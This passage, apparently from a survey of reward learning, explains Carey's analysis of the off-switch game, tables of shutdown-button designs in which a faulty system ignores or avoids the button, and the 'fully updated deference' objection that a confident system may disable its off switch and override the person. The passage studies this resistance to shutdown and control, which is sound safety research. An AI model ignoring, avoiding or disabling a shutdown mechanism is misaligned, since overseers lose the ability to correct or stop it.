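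Carey shows that a simple bug can stop uncertainty about the reward from making a system defer. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and each is equally likely. One system in ten has a sign error and believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. Both possible values, 2 and 54, are greater than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person says, even if it knows θ exactly. In 5% of games the system is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. Averaged over all games, this is a loss of 2.5, which outweighs anything the person can gain in the others.

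Carey then adds a shutdown button in several versions. The last column shows the best average result the person can achieve.

| Design | What the faulty system does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | Below 0 |
| Its code forces it to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Its code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the button | Avoids the button | Below 0 |
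| It gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a correct system also does | 0 |
| Shutdown pays as much as carrying on, and avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Shutdown pays as much as carrying on, and avoiding the button gains a little | Avoids the button | Below 0 |

The last two rows test indifference, and whether it works depends on a trivial detail, such as whether the system could find a use for the button's parts. The off-switch theorem doesn't rule out these failures, because it assumes that the robot's belief is correct. Carey chose the bug, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no reason to remove it and a slight reason to keep it. He considers this feasible but doesn't build one.

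### Fully updated deference

A broader objection applies even without a bug. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it expects to learn something from the person. Once it has learned everything it can from them, deferring has no further value, and it will act on its own estimate even if the person protests. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, after an article on the website Arbital that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that in their model the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the reward, and that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

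One reply is that a fully updated system with a correct belief already does what the person wants, so it has little need to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot that knows the person's reward exactly still has a reason to listen if the person knows something about the world that it doesn't, such as a planned closure of the cheap line.

Stuart Russell and others also reply that designers should give every possible reward function some probability at the start, so that no amount of evidence can rule out the true one. This prevents failures caused by leaving out the true reward function, but it doesn't ensure that the system keeps deferring. After 100 misleading trips, the ticket assistant still gives "time-minded" a probability of two in a billion. By its estimate, asking about the pass would prevent an expected harm of about 0.00000004 and lose 0.5 through the traveller's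 mistakes.

To keep its probabilities accurate, the system would also have to doubt its model of the human, its categories of action and anything else that might be wrong. Carey argues that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, and that any shortcuts would have to work in every future situation where they mattered. Skalse and Abate think nobody will ever fully remove misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a system that modifies itself might discard concepts it doesn't need for its reward. If it lost the ability to represent consent, for example, it would treat corrections about consent as noise. This argument is theoretical, and the paper does not claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

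The objection is weaker where behaviour can't settle the question, as with Rewards A and B. When the railway reroutes the local train, asking the commuter is worth 8 on average and guessing is worth 6.5, whether the record covers ten days or ten years. The danger is with questions that a long record appears to have settled.

### Matching tests to conditions

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that we should trust a reward-learning method only if it tolerates moderate errors in its assumptions about people. It also asks whether a method converges on a good reward, what errors remain if it doesn't, and how to optimise a reward safely when it may be slightly wrong. The conditions are matched below with the tests available for an assistant in long use.

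| Condition for trust | Available test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has seen enough to act well | Bound on the loss across its belief | Whether the human model behind the belief is right |
| The human model fits the person | Comparison of the best candidate's predictions with actual choice frequencies | Errors that a flexible reward or an adjustable β can absorb |
| The belief is calibrated | Trials on simulated people with known rewards | Whether real people behave like the simulated ones |
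| The reward still applies when conditions change | Bound on the loss in the new environment, or distance from a reference reward | Changes nobody foresaw, and any user without a reference reward |
| The reward survives strong optimisation | New policies trained from scratch, and scoring on unusual transitions | Situations that the tests never reach |
| The person's wants are still the same | Comparison of recent choices with older ones | Whether any change came from the person's life, from learning or from the assistant |
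| The person can still stop the system | Separate verification of a small shutdown module | Whether a confident system would find a way round it |
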